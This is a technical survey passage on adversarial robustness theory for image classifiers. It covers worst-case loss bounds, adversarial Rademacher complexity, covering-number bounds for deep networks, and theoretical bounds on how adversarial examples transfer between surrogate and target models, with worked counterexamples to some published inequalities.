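In practice an attack finds only an approximation to x_f. If f's loss at the attacked input x_a is within η of its worst-case loss, the same argument gives

W_f(x) − W_g(x) ≤ L_f(x_a) − L_g(x_a) + η

However, finding a value for η requires a sound upper bound on f's worst-case loss. The first inequality doesn't require such a bound for either model, but it requires an upper bound on the gap across the whole ball.

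### How loose the two bounds can be

The table compares both bounds with the true difference. In the first three rows, the ball is [−1, 1].

| Losses | Difference of worst cases | Gap at the worst input | Largest loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + t and 1 + 0.5t | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 + t and 1.5 + 0.5t | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 + t and 1 − t | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear, weights (3, −4) and (−4, 3) | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

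In the second row, both losses reach 2 at t = 1. The sharper bound uses the gap at that point, which is 0, whereas the largest gap is 1, at t = −1, where the losses are 0 and 1. The third row is the first section's example of opposite slopes on a wider interval, and both bounds give 2.

The last row uses two linear models at the origin, with ε = 0.1 in the maximum norm and minus the score as the loss. Each model's worst-case loss is ε times the 1-norm of its weights, which is 0.7 for both. The gap between the models is itself a linear function, with weights (7, −7) up to sign, and it reaches 0.1 · 14 = 1.4. For linear models at the origin, the inequality is the reverse triangle inequality for the dual norm:

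ε · |‖w‖ − ‖v‖| ≤ ε · ‖w − v‖

Two weight vectors can have the same length and point in very different directions. If the loss is logistic instead of the negative of the score, both worst-case losses are 1.10 and the largest gap between the two models' losses is 0.7.

These examples also show that the inequality has no converse. Multiplying both weight vectors by 100 raises the largest score gap to 140 but leaves the difference between the worst cases at zero. Two models with equal worst-case losses can therefore disagree by arbitrarily large amounts at individual inputs.

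The proof also shows when the bounds are exact. If f has the higher worst-case loss, the sharper bound can be loose only because the proof replaces L_g(x_g) with L_g(x_f), so it is exact when x_f is also a worst input for g. The first inequality is exact when the models share a worst input and the gap between them is also largest there. The models in the first row meet both conditions. Those in the second row share a worst input, but the gap between them is larger elsewhere. Both bounds are therefore tight for the class of all pairs of models, though not for every pair.

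### Why learning theory needed the inequality

A network can withstand attacks on its training images and still fail under attacks on new ones. Xiao, Fan and colleagues adversarially trained VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with a maximum-norm radius of 8/255. PGD caused errors on 0.02% of the training images and 58.92% of the test images. An ordinarily trained VGG-19, tested without attacks, misclassified 0% of the training images and 10.45% of the test images. Xiao, Fan and colleagues report that training methods from 2020 and 2021 reduced the difference between training and test error under attack to about 20 percentage points.

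The robust generalisation gap is the average worst-case loss on new data minus the average on the training data. To bound it, theorists ask how well a class of models can fit random noise. They give each of the n training examples a random sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and multiply its worst-case loss by that sign. They then look for the model with the highest average of these products. The expected value of this highest average is the adversarial Rademacher complexity, written R below. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

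robust generalisation gap ≤ 2R + 3 · √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and δ = 0.01, the last term is only 0.022, so the bound is useful if R is small. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so this work often uses the ramp loss instead. This loss is 1 if the right class's lead over the other classes is zero or negative, 0 if the lead is at least a chosen γ, and falls linearly in between.

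R involves a maximum over infinitely many models, and a cover replaces them with finitely many. A ζ-cover is a set of models such that every model in the class is within distance ζ of some member, and the covering number is the size of the smallest ζ-cover. For N models with losses between 0 and 1, R is at most a constant times √(ln N / n). Replacing each model in the class with its nearest cover member adds at most ζ to this bound. Dudley's integral combines covers for all values of ζ into a tighter bound.

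Two models are close in this sense if their worst-case losses are close on the training examples. Each model has its own worst inputs, and for deep networks nobody has a formula for them. The inequality lets us bound the difference between the worst-case losses without finding these inputs. If two models' ordinary losses differ by at most ζ throughout the ball around each training example, their worst-case losses on these examples also differ by at most ζ.

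Xiao, Fan and colleagues illustrate this with the function wx, where x is a single number with |x| = B and the weight w lies between −M and M. Changing w by ζ/B changes wx by ζ, so about MB/ζ evenly spaced weights form a ζ-cover. Inputs in the perturbation ball can be as large as B + ε, so M(B + ε)/ζ weights are enough to cover the worst cases. With M = B = 1, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.01, the number of weights rises from 100 to 110.

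The slack in the earlier examples matters little here, because a fine cover always has a member so close to f that even the largest difference between their losses is tiny. The slack matters much more for comparing two given models that are far apart.

### Linear models and the dimension factor

In 2018, Khim and Loh introduced adversarial Rademacher complexity. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett also introduced it that year, in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, and proved lower bounds for it. Both teams could treat linear models directly, using the exact value of the largest drop in the score that a perturbation can cause. For perturbations of size at most ε in the maximum norm, this drop is ε times the 1-norm of the weights.

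Suppose the Euclidean norm of the weights is at most r. Their 1-norm is then at most r√d, where d is the number of input coordinates. The n random signs typically add up to about √n in size, so averaging over the examples leaves an extra term of about εr√(d/n). Yin and colleagues proved that

max(R₀, c · εr√(d/n)) ≤ R ≤ R₀ + εr√(d/n)

where R₀ is the ordinary Rademacher complexity and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor, so the factor √d is real. It disappears if one limits the 1-norm of the weights instead. In experiments on handwritten digits, Yin and colleagues found that penalising the 1-norm reduced the robust generalisation gap. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* later halved the extra term in the upper bound and extended the analysis to other norms.

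How much √d matters depends on the data. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, ε√d is 1.74. The corresponding quantity in the usual bound on R₀ is the Euclidean length of the images. An image whose 3,072 values all equal 0.5 has a length of 27.7, so the extra term would add about 6%. For inputs of length 1, the extra term would be larger than the ordinary one.

Some problems do require many more examples for robustness. Yin and colleagues describe a result by Schmidt and colleagues in which a learner must tell two well-separated spherical Gaussian distributions apart. The learner needs only a constant number of examples for ordinary accuracy, but a number proportional to √d for robustness in the maximum norm.

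### The obstacle in deep networks

For ordinary losses, proofs usually handle a network one layer at a time, treating the inputs to each layer as fixed once the earlier layers have been dealt with. But worst-case inputs depend on all the layers together, so removing or changing the last layer also changes the inputs to the first.

Early work avoided this problem by replacing the worst-case loss with a surrogate. Khim and Loh moved the maximisation inside the network, layer by layer. Yin and colleagues used a semidefinite relaxation for networks with one hidden layer. Both surrogates are upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a low average surrogate loss on the training data, together with a small complexity term, limits the worst-case loss on new data. But the surrogate's training average can be far above the average worst-case loss, so these results don't bound the robust generalisation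 gap itself.

In 2021, Gao and Wang used the loss after a one-step attack. Their bound requires the loss gradient to have size at least κ everywhere, and the bound grows without limit as κ approaches zero. This condition is hard to meet when predictions are confident, because cross-entropy is almost flat there.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018) instead treated the worst-case loss as the ordinary loss on a new data distribution, made by moving every input to its worst nearby input. This new distribution depends on the model, so they bounded the loss over all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the original. That distance measures how far data must move on average to turn one distribution into the other. The set includes distributions the attack cannot produce, because some inputs may move further than ε if others move less. The bound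 can therefore be looser, but it reduces to an ordinary bound at ε = 0.

### Covering weights or perturbations

The first covers for the true worst-case loss were large. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* used a cover of the weights of networks with one hidden layer. A ball of radius r in a space with D dimensions has a ζ-cover with at most (3r/ζ)^D members, so the logarithm of the covering number is proportional to the number of weights. R depends on the square root of this logarithm, which makes the bound depend on the width of the network.

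Xiao, Fan and colleagues extended this method to networks of any depth. For a network f and a cover member g, their lemma gives an input near each training example, so they can compare both networks at the same input. They then replace f's weight matrices with g's, one layer at a time. If the matrices in layer j differ by δ_j, replacing that layer changes the output by at most the product of δ_j, the norms of the other layers, and the length of the input. Adding up these bounds shows how finely each matrix needs to be covered.

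Also in 2022, Mustafa, Lei and Kloft covered the perturbation ball instead. They replaced each training example with finitely many perturbed copies, so that every point in the ball is near one of them. Ordinary covering bounds then apply to the enlarged dataset. The number of copies grows exponentially with d, and its logarithm adds a factor of at least √d to the bound.

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) removed these factors in *Bridging the Gap*. In the table, m is the number of hidden neurons, h is the largest layer width, including the input, and l is the number of layers.

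| Work | Depth | What the cover approximates | Explicit dependence on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* | one hidden layer | weights | √(d(m + 1)) |
| Xiao, Fan and colleagues | any | weights | h√(l · ln l) |
| Mustafa, Lei and Kloft | any | perturbations | at least √(ld) |
| Xiao, Sun and colleagues | any | layer outputs | logarithmic in width and d |

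The first work in the table also has a bound without the width factor, but it needs further assumptions.

Such factors can make the bound very large. Suppose a network has 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 neurons and one output, the squared entries of each weight matrix sum to at most 1, and no perturbed input is longer than 1. With 50,000 training examples and a loss that changes no faster than the score, the bound by Xiao, Fan and colleagues on R is about 215. This is vacuous because the ramp loss never exceeds 1. Bringing the bound below 1 would take over two billion examples.

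### The uniform cover

In 2017, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky had proved a bound for ordinary losses in which width and dimension appear explicitly only in a logarithm. They covered each layer's outputs rather than its weights, using a result by Maurey.

Let A be an m × d weight matrix whose entries have absolute values that add up to at most a. Then A is a weighted average of matrices that each have a single nonzero entry, equal to a or −a. There are 2dm such matrices. Draw k of them at random, using the weights of the average as probabilities, and let A′ be the mean of the k draws. The expected squared distance between A′ and A is at most a²/k, so some draw gives a distance of at most a/√k. For any input of length at most b, the outputs of A and A′ then differ by at most ab/√k. There are at most (2dm)^k possible sequences of draws. A tolerance of ζ therefore needs k ≈ a²b²/ζ², and the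 logarithm of the covering number is about

(a²b²/ζ²) · ln(2dm)

Bartlett and colleagues applied Maurey's result to the fixed training inputs. Xiao, Sun and colleagues define a uniform cover, a set of matrices that covers a layer's outputs for every batch of inputs the layer might receive when attackers perturb the data. Their definition allows a different cover matrix for each batch, which isn't quite enough for the proof. The intermediate adversarial example depends on the cover matrix, so we must choose the matrix before we know the example. Choosing A′ by its distance from A, as above, solves this because the same A′ then works for all inputs of length at most b. The covering number stays the same.

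For ReLU networks, and ignoring constants and logarithms, their main result is

robust generalisation gap ≲ (B̃ρ · s₁ · … · s_l / √n) · (the sum of (a_i/s_i)^(2/3) over all layers)^(3/2) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)

Here s_i bounds the spectral norm of layer i, a_i bounds the sum of its absolute weights, ρ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, and B̃ is the largest Euclidean length of any perturbed training input. Replacing B̃ with B, the largest length of an unperturbed training input, gives the first version of the bound by Bartlett and colleagues. If perturbations are at most ε in the maximum norm, B̃ is at most B + ε√d. The lower bound for linear models also contains ε√d, so no proof can remove that term in general.

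The match holds only for the first version. The second replaced a_i with a smaller norm, the sum of the Euclidean lengths of a matrix's rows or columns. Xiao, Sun and colleagues call the difference relatively minor, although by their inequality the two norms can differ by a factor of √d.

### What the matching bounds leave unexplained

The bound can still depend on width through a_i/s_i, although width is no longer an explicit factor. For example, many Lipschitz networks use orthogonal layers. A 512 × 512 orthogonal matrix has a spectral norm of 1. Its rows have length 1, so the absolute values of its entries add up to at least 512, and to 11,585 if they are all equal. For three such layers, with B̃ρ = 1 and 50,000 examples, the main term of the bound is between 12 and 269, even without the omitted constants and logarithms, so the bound is again vacuous for a loss that never exceeds 1.

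Xiao, Fan and colleagues report that their bounds exceed a billion for the VGG networks they trained on CIFAR-10. They describe the size of norm-based bounds as an open problem for both ordinary and worst-case losses.

Xiao, Sun and colleagues conclude from the matching bounds that ordinary and robust generalisation have nearly the same complexity. However, two quantities can differ even when their upper bounds match. The adversarially trained VGG-19 had a generalisation gap of 26.34 percentage points without attacks and 58.90 under attack. The weights are the same in both cases, and at 8/255 B̃ is close to B for typical images. The margins may differ, but the bounds are so loose that even if their ratio closely matched the ratio of the gaps, this would be weak evidence.

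Xiao, Fan and colleagues attribute part of the difference to a factor in their bound that is larger for worst-case losses. That factor includes the width h. Their own lower bound doesn't contain h, and the uniform cover later removed it from the upper bound, so h came from the method of proof and cannot explain why robust generalisation is harder.

The measurements of weight norms are more informative. Across 88 trained networks, adversarial training consistently gave a larger product of layer norms relative to the margin than ordinary training. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced the norms and the robust generalisation gap but made the training data harder to fit. At a weight decay of 0.01, training failed completely. Large norms and poor robust generalisation thus tend to occur together, though this doesn't establish how much of the gap the norms cause.

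### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers apply the same method to other models. *Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025) studies networks whose layers imitate the steps of an iterative algorithm. It builds a cover of the networks' parameters, then uses Lipschitz constants to turn this into a cover of their outputs under attack. *On the Generalization of Adversarially Trained Quantum Classifiers* (2025) also uses covering numbers and Dudley's integral.

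In *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025) prove that the number of extra examples needed for robustness does not depend on d when the target depends on only a few directions in the input. They use the squared loss and Euclidean perturbations, and assume that the target and these directions are independent of the rest of the input. Averaging a predictor over the irrelevant directions then never increases its average worst-case loss, so an optimal predictor can ignore them. The √d factors above come from attacks in the maximum norm, so this result doesn't contradict them.

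Two papers from late 2026 use covers in the uniform norm, which measures the largest difference between two functions over all inputs. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) bounds the size of such covers for ReLU networks and extends the result to their worst-case losses. By the two-model inequality, a uniform cover of the ordinary losses gives a cover of the worst-case losses with the same tolerance, whatever the perturbation radius. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) similarly converts a uniform cover of a function class into a cover of its counterpart on perturbation balls, but with twice the tolerance.

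*Does Order Matter* (2026) instead derives a lower limit on complexity from overfitting. Suppose the labels contain noise, so that no model can have an average squared error below σ² on new data, but a model reaches σ² − τ on its training data. If its Lipschitz constant is K, perturbations of size ε change its predictions by at most Kε. Its worst-case training error is then at most (√(σ² − τ) + Kε)², and this is still below σ² if

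Kε < σ − √(σ² − τ)

With σ = 0.5 and τ = 0.09, the condition is Kε < 0.1. The worst-case error on new data is at least σ², so the robust generalisation gap must be positive. Rademacher complexity bounds this gap from above, so under these conditions the complexity of the worst-case losses cannot be arbitrarily small, even with a better cover.

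## From 2018: bounds on whether an attack transfers to another model

An attacker who cannot see a model's weights can compute an adversarial example on a different model, the surrogate, and try it on the target. Such attacks often work, even between models with different architectures. The two-model inequality doesn't explain why, because it only limits how far the two models' worst-case losses can differ. A transferred attack uses one particular input, which the attacker chose because the surrogate has a high loss there, and the target's loss at that input can be anything up to its own worst-case loss.

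Since 2018, researchers have looked for properties of the two models that make this loss high or keep it low. In experiments, they have found several that correlate with transfer, especially the angle between the models' loss gradients. But most bounds that use these properties are vacuous under realistic conditions, and two published inequalities fail on simple examples.

### Gradient alignment

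Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, started from the first-order estimate of the loss. Let a be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at x, and b the gradient of the target's loss. In the Euclidean norm, the step of length ε that most increases the surrogate's estimated loss points along a. This step changes the target's loss by about

ε · (a · b) / ‖a‖ = ε · ‖b‖ · cos(a, b)

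A direct attack on the target would raise its loss by about ε · ‖b‖. The cosine, called gradient alignment, is therefore the fraction of that increase that the transferred attack achieves. If the target's gradient b is small, no surrogate's attack can raise the loss much, as long as the estimate is accurate.

The two linear models in the previous section have weights (3, −4) and (−4, 3), and their loss is minus the score. Their worst-case losses are equal, but their alignment is −0.96. With ε = 0.1, an attack on the first model lowers the second model's loss by 0.48, although a direct attack would raise it by 0.5. If the second model had weights (4, −3), the alignment would be 0.96 and the transferred attack would raise its loss by 0.48. We therefore can't infer from equal worst-case losses whether an attack transfers.

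In the maximum norm, the best step depends only on the signs of the entries of a. The models with weights (3, −4) and (4, −3) have gradients with the same signs, so the best attack on one is also the best attack on the other, even though the gradients aren't parallel. The Euclidean cosine is therefore only a rough guide to whether such attacks transfer.

Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten eights and nines. They trained a simpler and a more complex version of each of six kinds of classifier, including linear models, small neural networks and random forests. The surrogates and targets had different training images. At a Euclidean radius of 1, pairs of models with higher alignment had a higher ratio of the target's error under transferred attacks to its error under direct attacks, and the correlation was statistically significant. Experiments with Android malware,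 in which the attacker adds features to an app to hide it from a detector, confirmed the main findings.

The length of the target's gradient was a less general predictor. Among models trained with the same algorithm, those with smaller gradients were less vulnerable, but this didn't hold across algorithms. The more complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. Transfer also depended on the stability of the surrogate's loss, which the gradient at x doesn't capture. If retraining a surrogate on other data changed its loss a lot, attacks computed on it transferred less well. Simpler models were more stable and usually made better surrogates.

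A first-order theory can miss vulnerabilities like that of the random forests, which have no useful gradient but still misclassified images under small transferred attacks. One tree classified an image as an eight if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack changed that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

A transferred attack sometimes does more damage than a direct one, although the first-order estimate implies that it never can. Demontis and colleagues observed this for attacks that tamper with training data, and cite the same observation for adversarial examples. A direct attack can get stuck at a poor local maximum of an irregular loss, while an attack on a smoother surrogate finds a better input. When the transferred attack does more damage, the direct attack must have fallen short of the target's worst-case loss.

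### An upper bound on the probability of transfer

Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, used gradient alignment to bound a probability. They say that an attack transfers at an input if both models classify the clean input correctly and both misclassify the attacked one. Their upper bound uses these quantities:

- A_f and A_g, the average clean losses of the surrogate f and the target g
- B, an upper limit on the Euclidean length of both models' loss gradients
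- β, the smoothness constant, which limits how fast the gradients change
- S_max, the largest cosine between the two models' gradients at any input
- m, the smallest loss that either model has for any wrong class at any clean input

For perturbations of Euclidean length at most ε,

P(transfer) ≤ (A_f + A_g) / (m − εB · (1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βε²)

as long as the denominator is positive.

The proof uses the fact that one step cannot fully follow two gradients that point in different directions. If the cosine between the gradients is at most S_max, a step of length ε advances by at most ε · √((1 + S_max)/2) along at least one of them. For that model, the loss for the right class rises by at most εB · √((1 + S_max)/2) + βε²/2, and the loss for any wrong class falls by at most εB + βε²/2. The prediction changes only if the two losses meet, so the clean loss for the right class must be at least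 as large as the denominator.

Few inputs can have such a high clean loss if the average is low. By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs with a loss of at least t is at most the average loss divided by t. Adding the shares for the two models gives the bound.

Gradient similarity has little influence on this bound. The factor after εB is 2 if the gradients are parallel at some input (S_max = 1) and 1.71 if they are orthogonal everywhere. Making all gradients orthogonal, which is hard, thus removes only 15% of the gradient term.

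### When the upper bound is informative

The radii used in experiments show how much the theorem demands. One of the attacks on CIFAR-10 in *TRS* has a maximum-norm radius of 0.02, which allows a Euclidean length of 1.11. Suppose that on every clean image both models give each wrong class a probability of at most 1%, so that m is 4.6. Suppose also that the average losses are 0.1 and that the gradients are orthogonal. The bound is then below 1 only if

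1.71 · εB + βε² < 4.4

Even without any curvature, B has to be below 2.3.

Such a small B tightly limits attacks on the surrogate. On an image where the right class has a loss of 0.1 and every wrong class has a loss of at least 4.6, an attack must close a gap of at least 4.5. Each of the two losses can change by at most εB, so no attack succeeds unless εB is at least 2.25. At that value, the condition above requires βε² to be below 0.56. So in this example, the bound is informative only if attacks barely work on such images and the loss surface is nearly linear.

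Trained networks can be far more curved than that. Qin and colleagues measured deviations from linearity of around 10 in networks trained against one- or two-step attacks. The deviation is at most βε²/2, so βε² was at least about 20 for these networks. The denominator can then be positive only if m exceeds about 20, which means no wrong class has a probability above about two in a billion on any clean image. For networks trained against longer attacks, their measurements show only that βε² was at least 0.2. ReLU networks generally have no finite β, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

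The constant m is an even more basic obstacle, because it is a minimum over all clean inputs. If either model gives a wrong class a probability of 0.9 on a single clean image, m is at most 0.105. Ordinary classifiers make some confident mistakes, so their denominator is negative at all but the smallest radii.

Yang and colleagues measured the success of attacks instead of the bound. They trained ensembles with a penalty on gradient similarity, either alone or combined with a penalty on large gradients near each training image. Under a 50-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10 with a maximum-norm radius of 0.01, the ensemble trained with only the similarity penalty had 0% accuracy, and the ensemble trained with both penalties had 50.5%. At a radius of 0.02, the accuracies were 0% and 15.1%.

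These results support the claim that dissimilar gradients alone don't prevent transfer. So does an earlier method that penalised only gradient similarity, which did not achieve low transfer rates between ensemble members. However, the gain in accuracy doesn't measure transfer alone, because smaller gradients also make each member harder to attack directly. Yang and colleagues found that the penalty on large gradients contributed slightly more than the penalty on similarity.

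### A lower bound that fails for identical models

A defender wants an upper bound on transfer, whereas an attacker wants a lower bound. Yang and colleagues proved one of these too. Let α be the probability that the attack fails on the surrogate, e_f and e_g the two models' error rates on clean inputs, and S_min the smallest cosine between their gradients. Then

P(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (e_f + e_g) − [ε(1 + α) − c_f(1 − α) + ε(1 − α) · √(2 − 2S_min)] / (ε − c_g)

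Here every successful attack must move the input at least a distance c_f along the surrogate's gradient. Moving it a distance c_g along the target's gradient is enough to fool the target at every input. The formula requires c_g to be below ε.

If the attack always succeeds on the surrogate and neither model makes mistakes on clean inputs, the bound is positive only if

c_f − c_g > ε · √(2 − 2S_min)

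If the two models are identical, every successful attack transfers, and the right-hand side is 0. But c_f is the minimum distance an attack needs across all inputs, while c_g is the maximum, and the curvature terms in their definitions push them further apart. So c_f cannot exceed c_g, and the bound is never above zero even though transfer is certain.

The bound becomes useful when the surrogate is much harder to fool than the target. Suppose c_f = 0.9ε and c_g = 0.1ε. If the gradients are parallel everywhere, the attack transfers with a probability of at least 0.89. If S_min is 0.9, the guaranteed probability falls to 0.39, and if S_min is below 0.68, there is no guarantee. S_min is a minimum over all inputs, so one input with poorly aligned gradients makes the bound vacuous.

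Yang and colleagues summarise the lower bound as C − k · √(1 − S_min), with positive constants C and k. They argue that c_g is small because the target's gradients are large. But by the same argument, c_f is small when the surrogate's gradients are large, and then C is close to zero.

For two-class problems, they also prove a bound that needs no gradients. Two models with error rates of at most e disagree on at most a fraction 2e of clean inputs. Suppose an attack changes the distribution of inputs by at most ρ in total variation, meaning that no event's probability changes by more than ρ. The models then disagree on at most 2e + ρ of the attacked inputs, so the target misclassifies at least 1 − α − 2e − ρ of them.

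With α = e = 0.05, the bound is 0.85 − ρ. It is strong if attacked inputs look like ordinary data, but they often don't. If a detector flags 90% of attacked images and 5% of clean ones, ρ must be at least 0.85, so the bound is zero or negative and guarantees nothing.

### Smoother surrogates and rougher targets

Even a vacuous bound can help researchers choose what to measure. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) used the lower bound to study why attacks transfer better from surrogates adversarially trained at a small radius than from ordinary surrogates, while training at a large radius makes transfer worse.

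A smoother surrogate has a larger c_f, which raises the bound, while less similar gradients lower it. Adversarial training affects both smoothness and gradient similarity. At a local minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero and the loss increase is about half the largest curvature times ε², so training against this increase penalises curvature. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found that smoothness rose quickly at small training radii and then changed little, while gradient similarity kept falling as the radius grew. They conjecture that the balance between the two explains why transfer first improves and then deteriorates.

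They also compared other ways of training the surrogate. The table shows how often attacks on CIFAR-10 surrogates fooled four target models at a maximum-norm radius of 4/255. Sharpness-aware minimization trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly. Mixup trains on blends of two images.

| Surrogate's training | ResNet50 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
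| Ordinary | 54.3% | 42.3% | 53.6% | 70.7% |
| Adversarial | 59.0% | 50.3% | 53.3% | 65.3% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 62.3% | 55.6% | 56.5% | 63.7% |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 76.1% | 64.3% | 74.5% | 88.5% |
| Strong mixup | 18.5% | 15.5% | 19.6% | 22.8% |

Penalizing input gradients made surrogates smoother than sharpness-aware minimization did, but attacks crafted on those surrogates transferred less often, so smoothness alone doesn't determine transfer. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to gradient similarity, which sharpness-aware minimization preserves better. Their experiments test whether success rates vary with smoothness and gradient similarity as the formula predicts.

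Zhang and colleagues also replaced the global constant β with the largest curvature at inputs from the data distribution. This maximum is easier to estimate and never larger than β. However, the error of a first-order estimate depends on the curvature along the path from x to x + δ, and attacked inputs may lie outside the data distribution. For example, the function tanh(10x) from the section on Lipschitz constants is almost straight at x = 1 but bends sharply near 0. A sound bound needs a constant that covers the inputs an attack can reach.

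Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, use the same measure of curvature in a new version of the upper bound, with separate constants for the two models. With q = √((1 + S_max)/2), it reads

P(transfer) ≤ A_f / (m_f − εB_f(1 + q) − β_f ε²) + A_g / (m_g − εB_g(1 + q) − β_g ε²)

The bound can be tighter because it no longer has to use the same constants for a smooth model as for a rougher one. Both denominators must still be positive, and m_f and m_g are still minima over all clean inputs.

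A less smooth target has a larger β_g, which on its own makes the second denominator smaller and raises the bound. Zimmer and Karame conclude that the bound falls instead, arguing that gradient similarity falls at the same time. Whether the drop in similarity is enough to lower the bound depends on the constants. Suppose that for both models m is 4.6, the average loss is 0.1, εB is 1 and βε² is 0.5. If S_max drops from 1 to 0 while β_g ε² rises to 1.5, the bound still increases, from 0.095 to 0.114.

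Their experiments do link rougher targets to weaker transfer. They varied the learning rate of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, since lower rates tend to give rougher networks. They generated attacks on ten surrogate models, within a maximum-norm radius of 8/255. At a learning rate of 0.1, the target had 95% accuracy on clean inputs and 0% under transferred attacks. At 0.0001, these figures were 83% and 48%. But the rougher network was more vulnerable to an attack that repeatedly queries the target, with accuracy falling from 26% to 13%.

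This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, who make networks smoother to reduce transfer. But they also train for dissimilar gradients, and Zimmer and Karame report that gradient similarity falls along with smoothness in their networks, so the two methods may share lower gradient similarity.

### Bounding the loss gap at the attacked input

Fan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, bound a loss instead of a probability. They consider the pointwise loss gap D(x) = L_g(x) − L_f(x), where f is again the surrogate and g the target. If the surrogate's loss at the attacked input is high and the gap there is small, the target's loss must be high too. Their theorem states that, for small perturbations δ, the average of D(x + δ)² is at most the average of the following sum:

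D(x)² + C‖δ‖² · ‖∇D(x)‖² + (1 + C)‖δ‖² · ‖∇L_f(x + δ)‖² + 2‖δ‖² · H_f(x + δ)

H_f is the sum, over input coordinates, of the absolute second derivative of the surrogate's loss. C is at most 1 and depends on the density of the data. The first two terms measure how much the models differ at the clean input, and the others measure how steep and curved the surrogate's loss is at the attacked input. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the target's loss at the attacked input is no higher than the surrogate's and that attacked inputs are less likely than clean ones.

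The inequality is false in this form. If the gap changes by a small amount h, its square changes by 2D(x) · h + h². The first term is proportional to the size of the perturbation, but every correction term in the theorem is proportional to the square of that size. So if the models already differ at x and the attack widens the gap, the corrections are too small to cover the change when the perturbation is small.

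For example, suppose the inputs are single numbers clustered around 0. The target's loss is 1 everywhere, and the surrogate's is about 2 + |x|. An attack with a radius of 0.01 moves each input away from 0. At x = 0.5, the squared gap rises from 2.25 to 2.28, but the corrections add only about 0.0003. The same happens at every other input, so the inequality also fails on average. A sound version could start from (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², which doubles the first term. It would also need a limit that the theorem lacks, on how sharply the target's loss bends between x and x + δ.

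Fan and colleagues then call the right-hand side K and derive a lower limit on the target's loss at the attacked input:

L_g² ≥ |L_f² − K|

This step fails for two models that ignore their inputs. Suppose the surrogate's loss is always 2 and the target's is always 1. The gap is −1 and all derivatives are zero, so K is 1 and the inequality becomes 1 ≥ 3, which is false.

The triangle inequality gives a correct version. At any input, L_g is at least L_f − |D|. If K really is an upper bound on the average squared gap, then

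average of L_g ≥ average of L_f − √K

In the example, this gives 2 − 1 = 1, which is the target's true loss. For a guarantee at a single input, K must bound the squared gap at that input, because a bound on the average allows a large gap at some inputs.

The target's loss must also exceed ln N, where N is the number of classes, to guarantee a mistake, because a correct prediction can have a loss of up to ln N, as shown in the first section. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, this threshold is about 6.9, so the surrogate's loss at the attacked input would have to exceed 6.9 + √K. Computing K requires the target's loss and gradient at the clean input, and an attacker who could obtain that gradient would have less need for a surrogate.

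Fan and colleagues' attack, TPA, optimises a substitute for their bound that is easier to compute. On ImageNet, it reached an average success rate of 90% against transformer models. The substitute is therefore useful for finding attacks that transfer, but this success does not make the original inequality valid.

### Models as samples

The bounds so far compare one surrogate with one target, but attackers often use several surrogates at once. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, treat models as random samples. The surrogates come from one distribution of models and the target from another. The risk of an attacked input is, roughly, the share of models that it fails to fool. The risk over the target distribution then has three parts:

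- the average risk on the surrogates that the attacker actually has
- the difference between this average and the risk over all surrogates of the same kind
- the transferability gap, which is the target distribution's risk minus the surrogate distribution's risk

The second part is a problem of generalisation, and Zheng and colleagues approach it with PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds how much worse a learned model does on new data than on its training data. Here the surrogate models take the place of the training examples, and the attacked input takes the place of the learned model. For n independent samples and losses between 0 and 1, the standard theorem holds with probability at least 1 − p:

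risk ≤ average risk on the samples + √((KL + ln(n/p)) / (2(n − 1)))

The theorem applies to randomly perturbed copies of the attacked input, so flatness matters in the theory. If the surrogates' loss barely changes around that input, the copies attack the surrogates about as well as the input does. KL measures how far the copies' distribution is from one that the attacker fixed before seeing the surrogates.

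The theorem gives a useful guarantee only with many more surrogates than attackers use. With ten surrogates and p = 0.05, the square root is 0.54 even if KL is zero, and KL is zero only if the attack ignores the surrogates. Suppose instead that the fixed distribution is Gaussian noise around a clean CIFAR-10 image, and that the attacker's distribution is the same noise around the attacked image. If the attack changes every coordinate by one standard deviation of the noise, KL is 3,072/2 = 1,536. Reducing the square root to 0.1 would then take about 77,500 independent surrogates, though a better choice of distributions could lower this number.

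More surrogates of the same kind don't reduce the transferability gap. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a vision transformer as the target. The two models may have the same training data, but they come from different distributions of models. The total variation distance between these distributions bounds the gap in principle, but if they have no model in common, the distance is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

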